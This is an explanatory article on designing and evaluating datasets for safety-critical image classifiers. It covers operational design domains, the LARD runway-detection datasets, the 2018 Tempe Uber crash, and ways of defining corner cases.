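# Building and evaluating datasets for safety-critical classifiers, including rare and extreme cases

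## Why does the safety of a classifier depend so much on its dataset?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to a category, such as whether a patch of a camera image contains a pedestrian or a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The term here also covers detectors, which report both what an object is and where it is in an image. A classifier is safety-critical when a wrong answer can contribute to injury or death, as with a pedestrian detector in a car or a runway detector in an aircraft. Modern classifiers mostly get their behaviour from machine learning, in which a programmer writes a procedure that derives the behaviour from a collection of examples. If the examples leave something out, the programmer usually has no other way to add it.

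### Learning from labelled examples

The usual method is supervised learning. People collect inputs, such as camera images, and attach to each one a label with the correct answer, such as "pedestrian" and a box around the person. The model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training algorithm changes the weights step by step to shrink a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. In the simplest case the loss is an average over the $n$ training examples,

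$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, $f(x_i)$ the model's answer and $L$ the penalty for the difference. Training rarely brings this average to zero. Even when it does, zero loss on the training data guarantees nothing about new images, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of US engineers and scientists, points out. Mathematical bounds on the error do exist, but they rest on assumptions that practice violates.

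So developers need data that the training algorithm has not used, and they normally divide their data into three sets. The algorithm uses the training set to adjust the model's weights. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model, choose settings and decide when to stop training, and they reserve the test set for a final, independent estimate of performance. They need both held-out sets because a developer who tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score has partly selected for luck, so that score will overstate how well the version performs. The test score avoids this bias only if nobody uses it to make choices.

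The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the EU's AI Act, follows the same three-way usage, but medical regulators do not. The US Food and Drug Administration uses "validation" to mean confirming that a finished device meets the requirements of its intended use. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quoted draft guidance in which the agency acknowledged that AI developers use the same word for data curation and model tuning. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that the agency wanted device makers to avoid the developers' usage in their submissions. Below, "validation set" has the machine-learning sense.

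Splitting the data protects against only one kind of error. If all three sets come from the same collection, and it contains no images taken in fog, the test score does not measure how the classifier performs in fog.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system reports a hazard. The system can miss a real hazard, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting a hazard that doesn't exist. The miss rate is the share of real hazards that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

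For concreteness, take an invented test set of 10,000 image patches, of which 100 show a pedestrian:

| Threshold | Pedestrians missed | False alarms | Miss rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 10% | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 600 | 2% | 94.0% |
| Never report anything | 100 | 0 | 100% | 99.0% |

When pedestrians are rare, a detector that never reports one can have higher overall accuracy than a detector that finds 98 out of 100 but raises many false alarms. So accuracy is a poor guide whenever the hazard is rare, as it usually is in safety work. Lowering the detection threshold catches more hazards but causes more false alarms, which can also be dangerous. A car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there can cause a rear-end collision, and a radiologist who gets hundreds of false warnings may stop reading them. To reduce both kinds of error, developers need a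 better model or a better sensor, and a better model often requires better data.

### Requirements on paper and requirements in data

Conventional safety software starts from written requirements. Engineers commonly follow the V-model, in which they work down from system requirements to detailed design and code, then back up, checking each level against its specification. A requirement might be that a controller applies the brakes within a fixed time of receiving a signal. A tester can check that, and a reviewer can trace it to particular lines of code.

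Nobody knows how to write a requirement for a pedestrian detector that specifies which combinations of pixel values amount to a person. According to the National Academies, the specification for a learned component is instead a set of training examples. This specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every possible image. Between the examples, safety depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between known examples should get an answer between their labels. The model's weights are little help to a reviewer checking this, because nobody can tell from millions of them where the gaps are.

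Training data can make a classifier unreliable in several ways. It may omit parts of the operating environment, or annotators may have drawn boxes badly or left them out. A model may also learn a shortcut. The National Academies mention a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Even with clean labels, minimising an average favours common cases over uncommon ones. This becomes a problem when the mix of cases changes, for instance when a hospital with many rural patients or military veterans adopts a medical imaging model trained at a university hospital. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate rises.

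The National Academies compare a 5 percent error rate, which is excellent on the image benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below $10^{-9}$ that safety engineers expect of critical subsystems. The first figure is a share of images and the second is a rate at which a subsystem fails, so the ratio between them means little. Still, no plausible conversion closes a gap of that size, and the committee concludes that statistical learning alone cannot reach such low failure rates. The rest of the system therefore has to tolerate some classifier errors, and its designers need data both to train the model and to estimate how many errors to expect and where.

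### The operational design domain and the long tail

"Where" needs a boundary, because no dataset can cover the whole world. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions for which engineers designed a system. The definition that the car industry uses comes from the standards body SAE International, and Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, quote it: it covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, along with the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A chest X-ray model could have an ODD too, in terms of scanner types and patient ages. Inputs outside the ODD are out-of-domain, and the system should recognise or exclude them without having to classify them correctly. Everything inside is the developer's responsibility. (Turning a phrase like "urban roads, most weather"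 into measurable parameters is a task of its own.)

A few conditions inside an ODD, such as a car ahead in daylight, make up most of the data. The long tail consists of the many other valid conditions that are each rare. Suppose that an ODD contains 300 such conditions and that each appears independently in one image out of 10,000. Together they account for about 3 percent of images, so a vehicle would encounter them constantly. Yet a random test set of 10,000 images would contain, on average, one example of each, and by chance would contain no examples of about 110 of them. A classifier that failed completely in one of the 300 conditions would lose only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy.

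Whether that loss matters depends on what happens when the classifier fails. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car supplier Bosch, contrast two notions of risk. Standard training counts every example equally, so a condition matters in proportion to its frequency. Safety engineers multiply exposure, meaning how often a situation arises, by the severity of the harm. For a classifier one can write this as

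$$\text{risk} = \sum_c p_c \, m_c \, s_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the frequency of condition $c$, $m_c$ the classifier's rate of dangerous errors in it and $s_c$ the severity of the result. A condition with a tiny $p_c$ can dominate the sum if $m_c$ and $s_c$ are large. Developers can push training towards this second notion by giving severe cases extra weight in the loss, or by including more of them than the road would supply. Both remedies require someone to have thought of the case and found examples of it. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which many detection datasets lack because they appeared on the streets later. A detector trained on such data would generally label the rider a pedestrian, though riders move much faster than people on foot.

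### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman, Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV controlled by an automated driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was developing, with one human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did almost to the tenth of a second.

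Uber allowed testing in Tempe at up to 45 mph, on urban and rural roads but not highways, at any time of day, and in most weather short of heavy rain or snow. The crash happened within all these limits, on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It then predicted where each object would go from its tracking history and a typical goal for its category. For a vehicle in a lane, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from the person's measured movement if the label stayed "pedestrian". It treated "other" objects as stationary. Whenever an object's category changed, the software discarded that object's tracking history.

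| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the SUV |
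| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; collision imminent |

The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the collision, but the system never labeled her a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. Accuracy figures for single images don't measure the effects of such changes.

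The Tempe crash is not a proven case of bad training data, though the suspicion is natural. The NTSB gives two slightly different explanations, and neither establishes that the training set had too few examples of people wheeling bicycles at night. In its account of the recorded data, the NTSB says that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. In its analysis, the NTSB says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and treats the wrong label as a separate failure.

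Several other failures had nothing to do with data. Uber designed the software to discard the tracking history. It also designed the software to hold back braking for one second when it responded 1.2 seconds before impact, because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Setting a classifier's threshold involves the same trade-off. After that second the software still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only when it could prevent a collision entirely. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure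 to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The National Academies use the crash as an example of how perception errors can kill, which is fair, but their short account omits these other failures.

The case is relevant to datasets because the event was uncommon but foreseeable. A one-day count after the crash found 66 pedestrians on that stretch, where northbound traffic averaged 16,800 vehicles a day. But Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators for such encounters, but its software design did not account for jaywalkers.

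Test data gathered in proportion to traffic on Mill Avenue would have consisted overwhelmingly of vehicles, and the system could have scored very well on them. That score would have helped to estimate how often the classifier errs in normal use. But it would have given almost no evidence of whether the classifier copes with the rare conditions in which an error is dangerous, which a dataset must also help to establish.

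## How is the operating environment turned into parameters and data requirements?

Uber's limits for testing in Tempe covered speed, road type, time of day and weather. An operator can use such limits to decide when to switch the system on, but someone collecting images needs more detail, such as how many pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk the images should include, and at what distances. Engineers therefore break the operational design domain into parameters, which are measurable or nameable properties of the operating conditions, each with a stated range or list of values. They then write data quality requirements, which are checkable statements of what a dataset must contain or satisfy.

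*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) is a public example from aviation that works through the whole process for a system that uses a camera to help land a civil aircraft. The data come from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), an open dataset that first appeared in 2023. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025), in *LARD*, report 14,433 training images, all of them synthetic views from Google Earth Studio. The test set has 2,221 more synthetic images and about a hundred frames from videos of real landings.

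### Six numbers for a landing

The system has to work out where the aircraft is relative to the runway. A detector draws a box around the runway, and a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box. The system then uses ordinary geometry to convert the corners into the aircraft's position and orientation. Cappi and colleagues design the data for the detector only.

They begin with the aircraft and leave the image for later. Pilots steer for the aiming point, which lies 300 metres beyond the threshold where the runway begins. Three numbers fix the aircraft's position relative to that point, and three more fix its attitude:

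| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | Distance along the ground to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | Steepness of the line down to the aiming point | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | Angle to the left or right of the centreline | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | Nose left or right of the runway's heading | −10° to 10° |
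| Pitch | Nose up or down relative to the horizon | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | Bank to either side | −10° to 10° |

All the positions and attitudes within these ranges make up the "generic landing approach cone", and the system-level ODD requires the system to permit a landing from anywhere in the cone. The six values for an approach determine whether it lies inside.

### Restrictions that go back to the system designers

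An object detector can find two parallel runways, but without further help it cannot tell which one the aircraft must land on. Cappi and colleagues therefore restricted the ODD to situations where the aircraft is in the approach cone of only one runway. They also required the whole runway to be visible and to have a "piano", the pattern of stripes near the threshold. They later chose Google Earth Studio to generate the images and found that it could not render bad weather or realistic nights, so they narrowed the ODD again to clear daylight.

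These limits come from a weakness of detectors and a gap in a rendering tool, and no airline asked for them. A data team cannot adopt them on its own authority, because a narrower ODD changes when a crew may use the system. Cappi and colleagues accordingly send the one-runway restriction back to the system level, where designers can renegotiate the architecture or the operating conditions. The price can be high. As Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, point out, airports with two or more runways handle 80 percent of commercial air traffic. (Some of that traffic would still satisfy the restriction, since runways at one airport can point in different directions.)

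Restrictions can also contradict the ranges. Taken literally, the definitions above put the threshold, where the runway starts, 300 metres before the aiming point, so an aircraft 150 metres from the aiming point has already passed the threshold. A forward-facing camera cannot see the whole runway from there, so the near end of the distance range breaks the visibility rule. This conflict is easy to miss without working out what the camera would see.

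### From the aircraft to the image

The detector receives pixels, so the engineers have to translate the cone into properties of images. For the geometric parameters they can use the standard camera equation,

$$w\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix} = K\,[R \mid t]\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\Z\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $(X,Y,Z)$ is a runway corner in the world and $(u,v)$ is the pixel where it appears. The matrix $[R \mid t]$ holds the aircraft's attitude and position, $K$ holds the camera's focal length and image centre, and $w$ is a scale factor.

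For concreteness, take a camera with a 60-degree field of view and images 1,024 pixels on a side. Its focal length is $512/\tan 30° \approx 887$ pixels. A runway 45 metres wide then spans about 7 pixels at the far end of the cone and about 80 pixels at a distance of 500 metres. The pitch range matters too. With the wings level and the nose pointing along the runway, the aiming point can appear at most 5.8 degrees above the image centre and 3.8 degrees below it, a band of roughly 150 pixels. A requirement to spread runways evenly over the picture would therefore be wrong. Cappi and colleagues did find the top and bottom of LARD's images nearly empty of runways, and they give the pitch range as one of two reasons. (The other is a watermark.)

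Engineers have to replace weather terms such as "mist" with ranges of contrast and brightness, and then justify the replacement, because no formula gives those ranges. The expected distribution of weather conditions may also depend on the place, since Toulouse and Montreal have different weather.

For the contents of the scene, Cappi and colleagues ask experts which visual concepts a person would use:

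- Primary concepts define a runway, such as its four-sided shape and main markings.
- Secondary concepts support the decision but may be absent, such as a control tower or tyre marks.
- Tertiary concepts, such as the colour of the surrounding vegetation, should have no influence.
- Quaternary concepts, such as cars or a central divider, show that the object is really something else, in this case a highway.

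These lists affect what the dataset must contain. For example, if a detector may use tyre marks but must not depend on them, the dataset needs runways without tyre marks. The lists also change with distance, because the markings can't be seen from more than a few kilometres away.

### Four requirements and what LARD could satisfy

Cappi and colleagues follow a draft aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, under which the ODD leads to data quality requirements. They chose four and tried to verify them on LARD:

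| Requirement | What it demands | Check on LARD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | The source can supply data fit for the purpose | Side-by-side examples of real and synthetic views | Unverified; left as future work |
| Completeness | The data cover the ODD | Plots of aircraft positions and airports | Positions span the cone; airports span the world |
| Representativeness | Each parameter covers its range and follows the specified distribution | Comparison of training and test sets on runway position, box shape and box size | Similar overall, with few large boxes |
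| Accuracy | Labels are faithful and unambiguous | Automatic projection of runway corners into the image | Met for synthetic images; a cockpit can hide corners in real ones |

The representativeness check is weaker than it looks. Representativeness is defined as a match with a specified distribution, which would normally come from an operational profile, meaning how often different conditions occur in actual use. Cappi and colleagues instead assumed that the test set represented the ODD faithfully and compared the training set with it. Two sets from the same image generator can agree closely even if neither resembles real approaches. The other requirements also depend on the unverified one, since covering the cone with synthetic images is of limited use if a detector treats them differently from camera images.

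### A third of the images were outside

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, later checked LARD's training images against the same ODD. They could check only the cone, because LARD's metadata don't cover weather or lighting. Only 7,868 of 12,212 images (64 percent) were inside the cone. The total is below 14,433 probably because they left out five runways reserved in LARD for experiments on adapting models to real footage.

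Many images in the dataset fall outside the cone it was designed around. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of working with a unified definition of an ODD. A simpler cause may be that Ducoffe and colleagues generated approaches by adding Gaussian noise to the centre of each parameter's range, and a Gaussian distribution has tails that extend beyond any limit. Small rates of overshoot also compound across parameters. If 93 percent of each parameter's values fall within range, independently of the others, only $0.93^6$, or about 65 percent, of images are within range on all six.

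Cappi and colleagues' completeness plots were poorly suited to finding images outside the operational design domain (ODD). The plots showed that every region of the cone contained images, but many other images could still have been outside it. They also showed positions without attitudes. Finding both gaps in coverage and images outside the ODD requires tracing each part of the ODD to the data and each data point back to the ODD.

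The idea is older than LARD. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a "domain coverage model", which divides the domain into parts and links each piece of data to the part where it belongs. If too many images trace to the same part, the division is too coarse and the links are useless. The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommended that training and test sets be traceable to the ODD, but acknowledged that nobody can say exactly how much data a given precision requires.

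Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, makes this more formal. He treats the ODD as a set $S$ of scenarios, each of which combines the possible motion of the vehicle, the possible motions of other road users and a description of the environment. A support function $\sigma$ maps each scenario $s$ to the data points that show it. One can then write the two directions as

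$$|\sigma(s)| \ge k \ \text{ for every } s \in S, \qquad D \subseteq \bigcup_{s \in S} \sigma(s),$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $k$ the minimum number of examples per scenario. The condition on the left fails when the data have a gap, and the one on the right fails when they contain strays. LARD's training set fails the right-hand condition for about a third of its images.

Rabe then proposes removing the strays, which he says in his abstract shrinks a dataset while preserving performance. The paper lists the experiments on driving datasets among its next steps, so this benefit is still a conjecture. Removing strays from training data may even hurt performance. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that training on a wider range than the system needs can make a model perform better and more stably.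 There is a stronger case for removing strays from test data, where they change what the score measures.

### How LARD 2.0 redrew the domain

Bougacha and colleagues, some of whom built the original LARD, concluded that its sampling produced unrealistic landings. Their new cone runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the threshold, so the aircraft no longer flies past the start of the runway. The lateral angle shrinks to ±3°, the vertical angle runs from −1.8° to −5.2° and the pitch from −15° to 5°. The permitted yaw and roll now depend on the distance:

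| Distance before the threshold | Yaw | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 4,500 m | ±24° | ±30° |
| 4,500 to 2,500 m | ±24° | ±15° |
| 2,500 to 280 m | ±18.5° | ±10° |

Bougacha and colleagues call this a tightening of the cone, which is odd because the vertical, pitch and yaw ranges all became wider. The more useful change is that the ranges depend on each other. A single range for roll is inadequate because a bank of 25 degrees is plausible five kilometres out but alarming at 500 metres.

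The new version covers 260 of the world's busiest airports. Most have several runways, so the labelling software now compares the aircraft's pose with the cone of every runway in view. It marks a runway "In ODD" if all the parameters are within range, and "Extended ODD" if one or more exceed their limits but stay within twice those limits. One image can contain a runway of each kind. The test half of the data has 53,610 "In ODD" runways and 8,178 "Extended ODD" runways.

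A buffer like this makes sense because the boundary is inexact, even though it is defined numerically. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same poses in several virtual globes and flight simulators, which place the same runway a few metres apart. Successive rotations of the simulated aircraft also affect one another. A pose near the boundary can therefore cross it for reasons unrelated to flying, and the extended zone lets evaluators be lenient about detections there.

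LARD 2.0 keeps the limit to clear daylight so that its image sources remain comparable. Cappi and colleagues had written that adding a flight simulator made this limit obsolete, and the image generator no longer required it.

### Checklists for the road

Six numbers can describe much of a final approach, where the geometry is standard and the sky is mostly empty. A city street can't be summarized so briefly, so the car industry has developed taxonomies, which are structured checklists of conditions. The main one is in ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503. Its 2022 draft has three top-level categories. Scenery includes drivable areas, junctions and temporary structures. Environmental conditions include wind, rain, snow, particulates, illumination and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself.

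A taxonomy becomes more useful when software can check the entries. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) encodes the ISO categories in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. In the paper's example, lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. The direction of travel has no default value, so whoever writes the ODD must choose one.

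The six-layer model, another German-developed checklist for driving, sorts the surroundings differently. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) defines the layers as the road network with its traffic guidance, roadside structures, temporary modifications, dynamic objects, environmental conditions and digital information. The sorting can be fussy, with a tree lying across the street classed as a temporary modification but a falling tree as a dynamic object. This detail is useful because an engineer who works through every layer is less likely to forget a whole class of conditions.

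The model leaves out the vehicle that records the data. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, add the vehicle and its sensors because a camera on a truck or tram can sit higher than one on a car, and a detector trained on the car's view may work poorly from the higher view. They also rate how much existing driving datasets record about each layer, and find that the datasets describe dynamic objects well, weather roughly and roadworks hardly at all. Researchers can look up the road layout afterwards in OpenStreetMap and estimate past weather from a meteorological service, but Kroth and colleagues found no comparable source for roadworks. An ODD can therefore include a condition that nobody can check the data for, as with LARD's missing weather metadata.

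These road taxonomies describe the world but not how it becomes the model's input. Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, combine the two approaches by using an ISO-style table for the aircraft system and a second table for the learned component, with added columns for each parameter's distribution and the sensor that supplies it. In their collision-avoidance example, the system table gives each aircraft's altitude as 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend depends only on the difference between the two aircraft's altitudes, so the data must cover those differences.

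### When the list omits a parameter

Conventions differ on how to treat conditions that an ODD does not mention. Skoglund and colleagues distinguish a restrictive ODD, which includes only what it lists, from a permissive one, which includes everything it does not exclude. Werner and colleagues, citing ISO 34503, assume that an unlisted attribute has no effect on the system, and add that developers must validate this assumption.

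LARD's operational design domain gives no range for camera noise or blur. A noisy image is out-of-domain under the restrictive convention, but the detector must handle it under the permissive one. If noise has no effect, the dataset doesn't need noisy images.

Dario and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this last assumption. They trained a small detector on 6,410 images from inside the cone and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images. The detector failed on 20 percent of the test images, meaning it missed the runway, placed the box too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there. They then altered the same test images without changing the recorded pose. With the strongest alterations, the failure rate was 29 percent for fog, 62 percent for defocus blur and 82 percent for noise. The cone check produced the same result for every altered image as for the original.

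Whether an image lay inside the cone hardly predicted failure. Dario and colleagues' published rates imply that the detector failed on about 22 percent of the unaltered test images outside the cone and about 20 percent of those inside. Properties that the metadata did not record affected failure here far more than the parameters with precise ranges did. The alterations were artificial and the detector had trained only on clear images, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about real cameras. But a developer could have argued that every test image lay inside the cone whether the detector failed on 20 percent of them or 82 percent.

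### Can anyone specify an image domain?

Many practitioners doubt that the operating environment can be turned into data requirements. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people at five companies that work on driving automation. One said the enormous input space makes it hard to write good data requirements and link them to what the car must do. Another asked how to define coverage for child pedestrians, and whether to base it on the size of the box around the child or on the surroundings. Dario and colleagues argue that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they lack a full specification, so demanding one for the inputs seems self-defeating. Cappi and colleagues first tried to define an image-level ODD as the infinite set of all images that could be seen during a landing, a definition they call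 unexploitable.

A data requirement has to name the properties that change the error rate enough to matter, but it doesn't have to determine the whole image. Two images with identical values for the six cone parameters can still differ in shadows, worn paint and the colour of the grass, and no table can specify all of that. Developers can rely on a broad sample of runways to cover the remaining variation. Writing and meeting such requirements is still hard, but parts of the work are routine. Dario and colleagues, for example, sorted 12,212 images into those inside the cone and those outside.

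Image-level parameters can also cover causes of failure that nobody listed. Dario and colleagues built a monitor that measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and quantity of edges, and rejects images whose values would have been extreme in the training data. The monitor needed no information about what had gone wrong. Under the strongest noise, brightness change and defocus blur, it caught every failure because it rejected every image. With a medium "frosted" blur, it caught 16 percent of the failures. It also rejected 19 percent of the unaltered test images, and the detector had handled most of the rejected ones correctly.

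The list of attributes that defines an operating domain may still be incomplete. Werner and colleagues count a domain as complete only if it omits no safety-relevant attribute, and they check this using experts, existing standards and additional datasets. These checks can find omissions but cannot prove that none remain. In practice, developers revise the list as they go. One of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees described selecting more samples from night or snow when a model performed badly in those conditions, and Cappi and colleagues likewise feed the detector's weaknesses back into the data process. Engineers can do this directly only for conditions that the data already record. LARD's metadata does not record haze, so they could not use it to look up how the detector performs in haze.

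## What counts as a corner case?

A corner case is, loosely, a valid but rare or extreme input that a classifier must still handle. Building a dataset requires a more precise definition, because rare and extreme inputs are not always the same ones, and neither kind is necessarily hard to classify. Researchers have based such definitions on where an input lies in the operational design domain (ODD), what is unusual about the scene, or how the input relates to the model and its training data. The choice of definition affects which images a developer collects.

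### Limits of the operating range

The geometric definition treats the ODD as a region whose axes are the parameters. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, set it out as part of the work of two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, on aviation guidance for AI. They sort data by position:

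| Category | Position |
|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the ODD |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with exactly one parameter at its limit |
| Feasible corner case | At a vertex of the ODD |
| Infeasible corner case | At a combination of limits that the system is not meant to handle, so outside the ODD |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD |
| Inlier | Inside only because of an error in handling the data |
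| Novelty | Inside according to the listed parameters, but outside if the list had been complete |

One example is a component used during take-off. It contains a learned model plus software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. The component's operational design domain (ODD) covers Mach numbers (airspeed divided by the speed of sound) from 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The model's ODD starts at 0 feet because there is too little data on take-offs below sea level to train it.

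| Mach number | Altitude | For the model | For the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| 0.4 | 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case |
| 0.4 | −1,300 ft | Outlier | Feasible corner case |
| 0 | 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |

An aircraft rolling along a sea-level runway at Mach 0.1 is an edge case for the model and an ordinary event for the component. Both labels are useful. Whoever tests the model needs data at sea level, because the model's range ends there. The component's designers need a way to keep lower altitudes away from the model and pass them to some other function. (The last point is infeasible because no runway is that high.)

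Some categories describe mistakes. A record at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet is an outlier. If a scaling error changes the altitude to 2,000 feet, the record becomes an inlier and looks just like good data. An outlier can also reveal a bad specification. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the component is not meant for them or its Mach limit is too low.

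Novelties come from missing parameters. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of air temperature. The same airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number in warm air, so a model that ignores temperature can receive a permitted input that is wrong for the situation and respond at Mach 0.3 as it should at Mach 0.225. Those numbers can only be illustrative, because the speed of sound grows with the square root of absolute temperature. Temperature alone would produce that gap only if the air at 14,000 feet warmed from its usual −13 °C to about 190 °C. The category is still useful. Hazy images that pass the cone check in the landing dataset LARD would belong to it if the detector was never meant to handle haze. Kaakai and colleagues warn that a system may be unable to spot novelties in operation, since engineers who knew how to detect them would have listed the parameter.

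Their definition of a corner case is inconsistent. They first require "at least one" parameter at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case too, although they call the categories disjoint. Later they write "two or more", and they also place feasible corner cases at the vertices, where every parameter is at a limit. The last two definitions are equivalent for a rectangle with two parameters but differ greatly for LARD's landing cone, which has six. Suppose a developer draws approaches uniformly from the six ranges and counts the outer 5 percent at each end as "at the limit". Then 47 percent of approaches have at least one parameter at its limit, 11 percent have two or more, and one in a million has all six. "Two or more" fits the take-off examples best, but it can make corner cases fairly common.

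An engineer can list geometric corner cases before any model exists, and an auditor can check the list against the data. But the list contains only extremes of the parameters somebody chose, and a classifier can also fail at values between those extremes.

### Levels of a traffic scene

Researchers on automated driving have mostly started from what a person would find strange on the road. Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, define a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the camera image is hard to predict but usually irrelevant to driving, as is a pedestrian behaving oddly far from the car's path. The researchers exclude predictable situations because they expect the driving system to handle them. Their proposed detector predicts the next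 video frame and looks for large prediction errors on people, riders and vehicles. It would not flag a tree lying across the road, because trees are not among its relevant classes.

Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, adopt that definition but list many cases that stretch it, including the tree. They use five levels, ordered by how hard a case is to detect in theory:

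| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Sensor readings | Dead pixels, a leaf on the windscreen, a low sun |
| Domain | The overall setting | Heavy snow, driving on the left in Britain |
| Object | A kind of thing not seen before | A bear in a residential street |
| Scene | Known things in odd places or numbers | A fallen tree, a demonstration, a rush-hour traffic jam |
| Scenario | Events over time | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer |

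Besides surprises, the scenario level includes "risky" scenarios, which are familiar but dangerous, such as overtaking a cyclist, and "novel" scenarios, which are unfamiliar but harmless, such as driving over a railway crossing with its gates open. A corner case at this level must therefore be rare or dangerous, but need not be both.

Later work extended the list. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021) added radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), as well as a "method layer" for cases caused by the limits of the model. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) includes people pictured on a billboard. A detector could correctly recognise them as people and still cause a false alarm.

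Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021) argue in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* that an ODD would by definition leave out many corner cases. Tables of parameter values can produce unusual combinations, but they miss cases that depend on time. In one of their examples, a pedestrian crossing at a junction disappears behind other traffic and then reappears. A description of only the image in which the pedestrian is hidden would not include the pedestrian. An engineer could add a parameter for how long a person has been hidden, but only after thinking of the case. A list of corner case levels mainly helps engineers think of such cases. Breitenstein and colleagues wrote their examples almost as stage directions so that a crew could record them.

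### Cases that trouble the model

Lists like these can be long and still say little about which cases a particular model gets wrong. A definition by effect starts from the loss and weights it by how much the mistake matters. An input $x$ is a corner case if

$$\min_{\hat y}\int w(x,y,c)\,L(\hat y,y)\,p(y\mid x)\,dy > \tau.$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the correct answer is $y$, $L$ is the loss for answering $\hat y$ instead, and $w$ is a relevance weight that can depend on the task context $c$, such as the distance to the object. The left side is the lowest expected weighted loss over all possible answers, and $\tau$ is a threshold the developer chooses.

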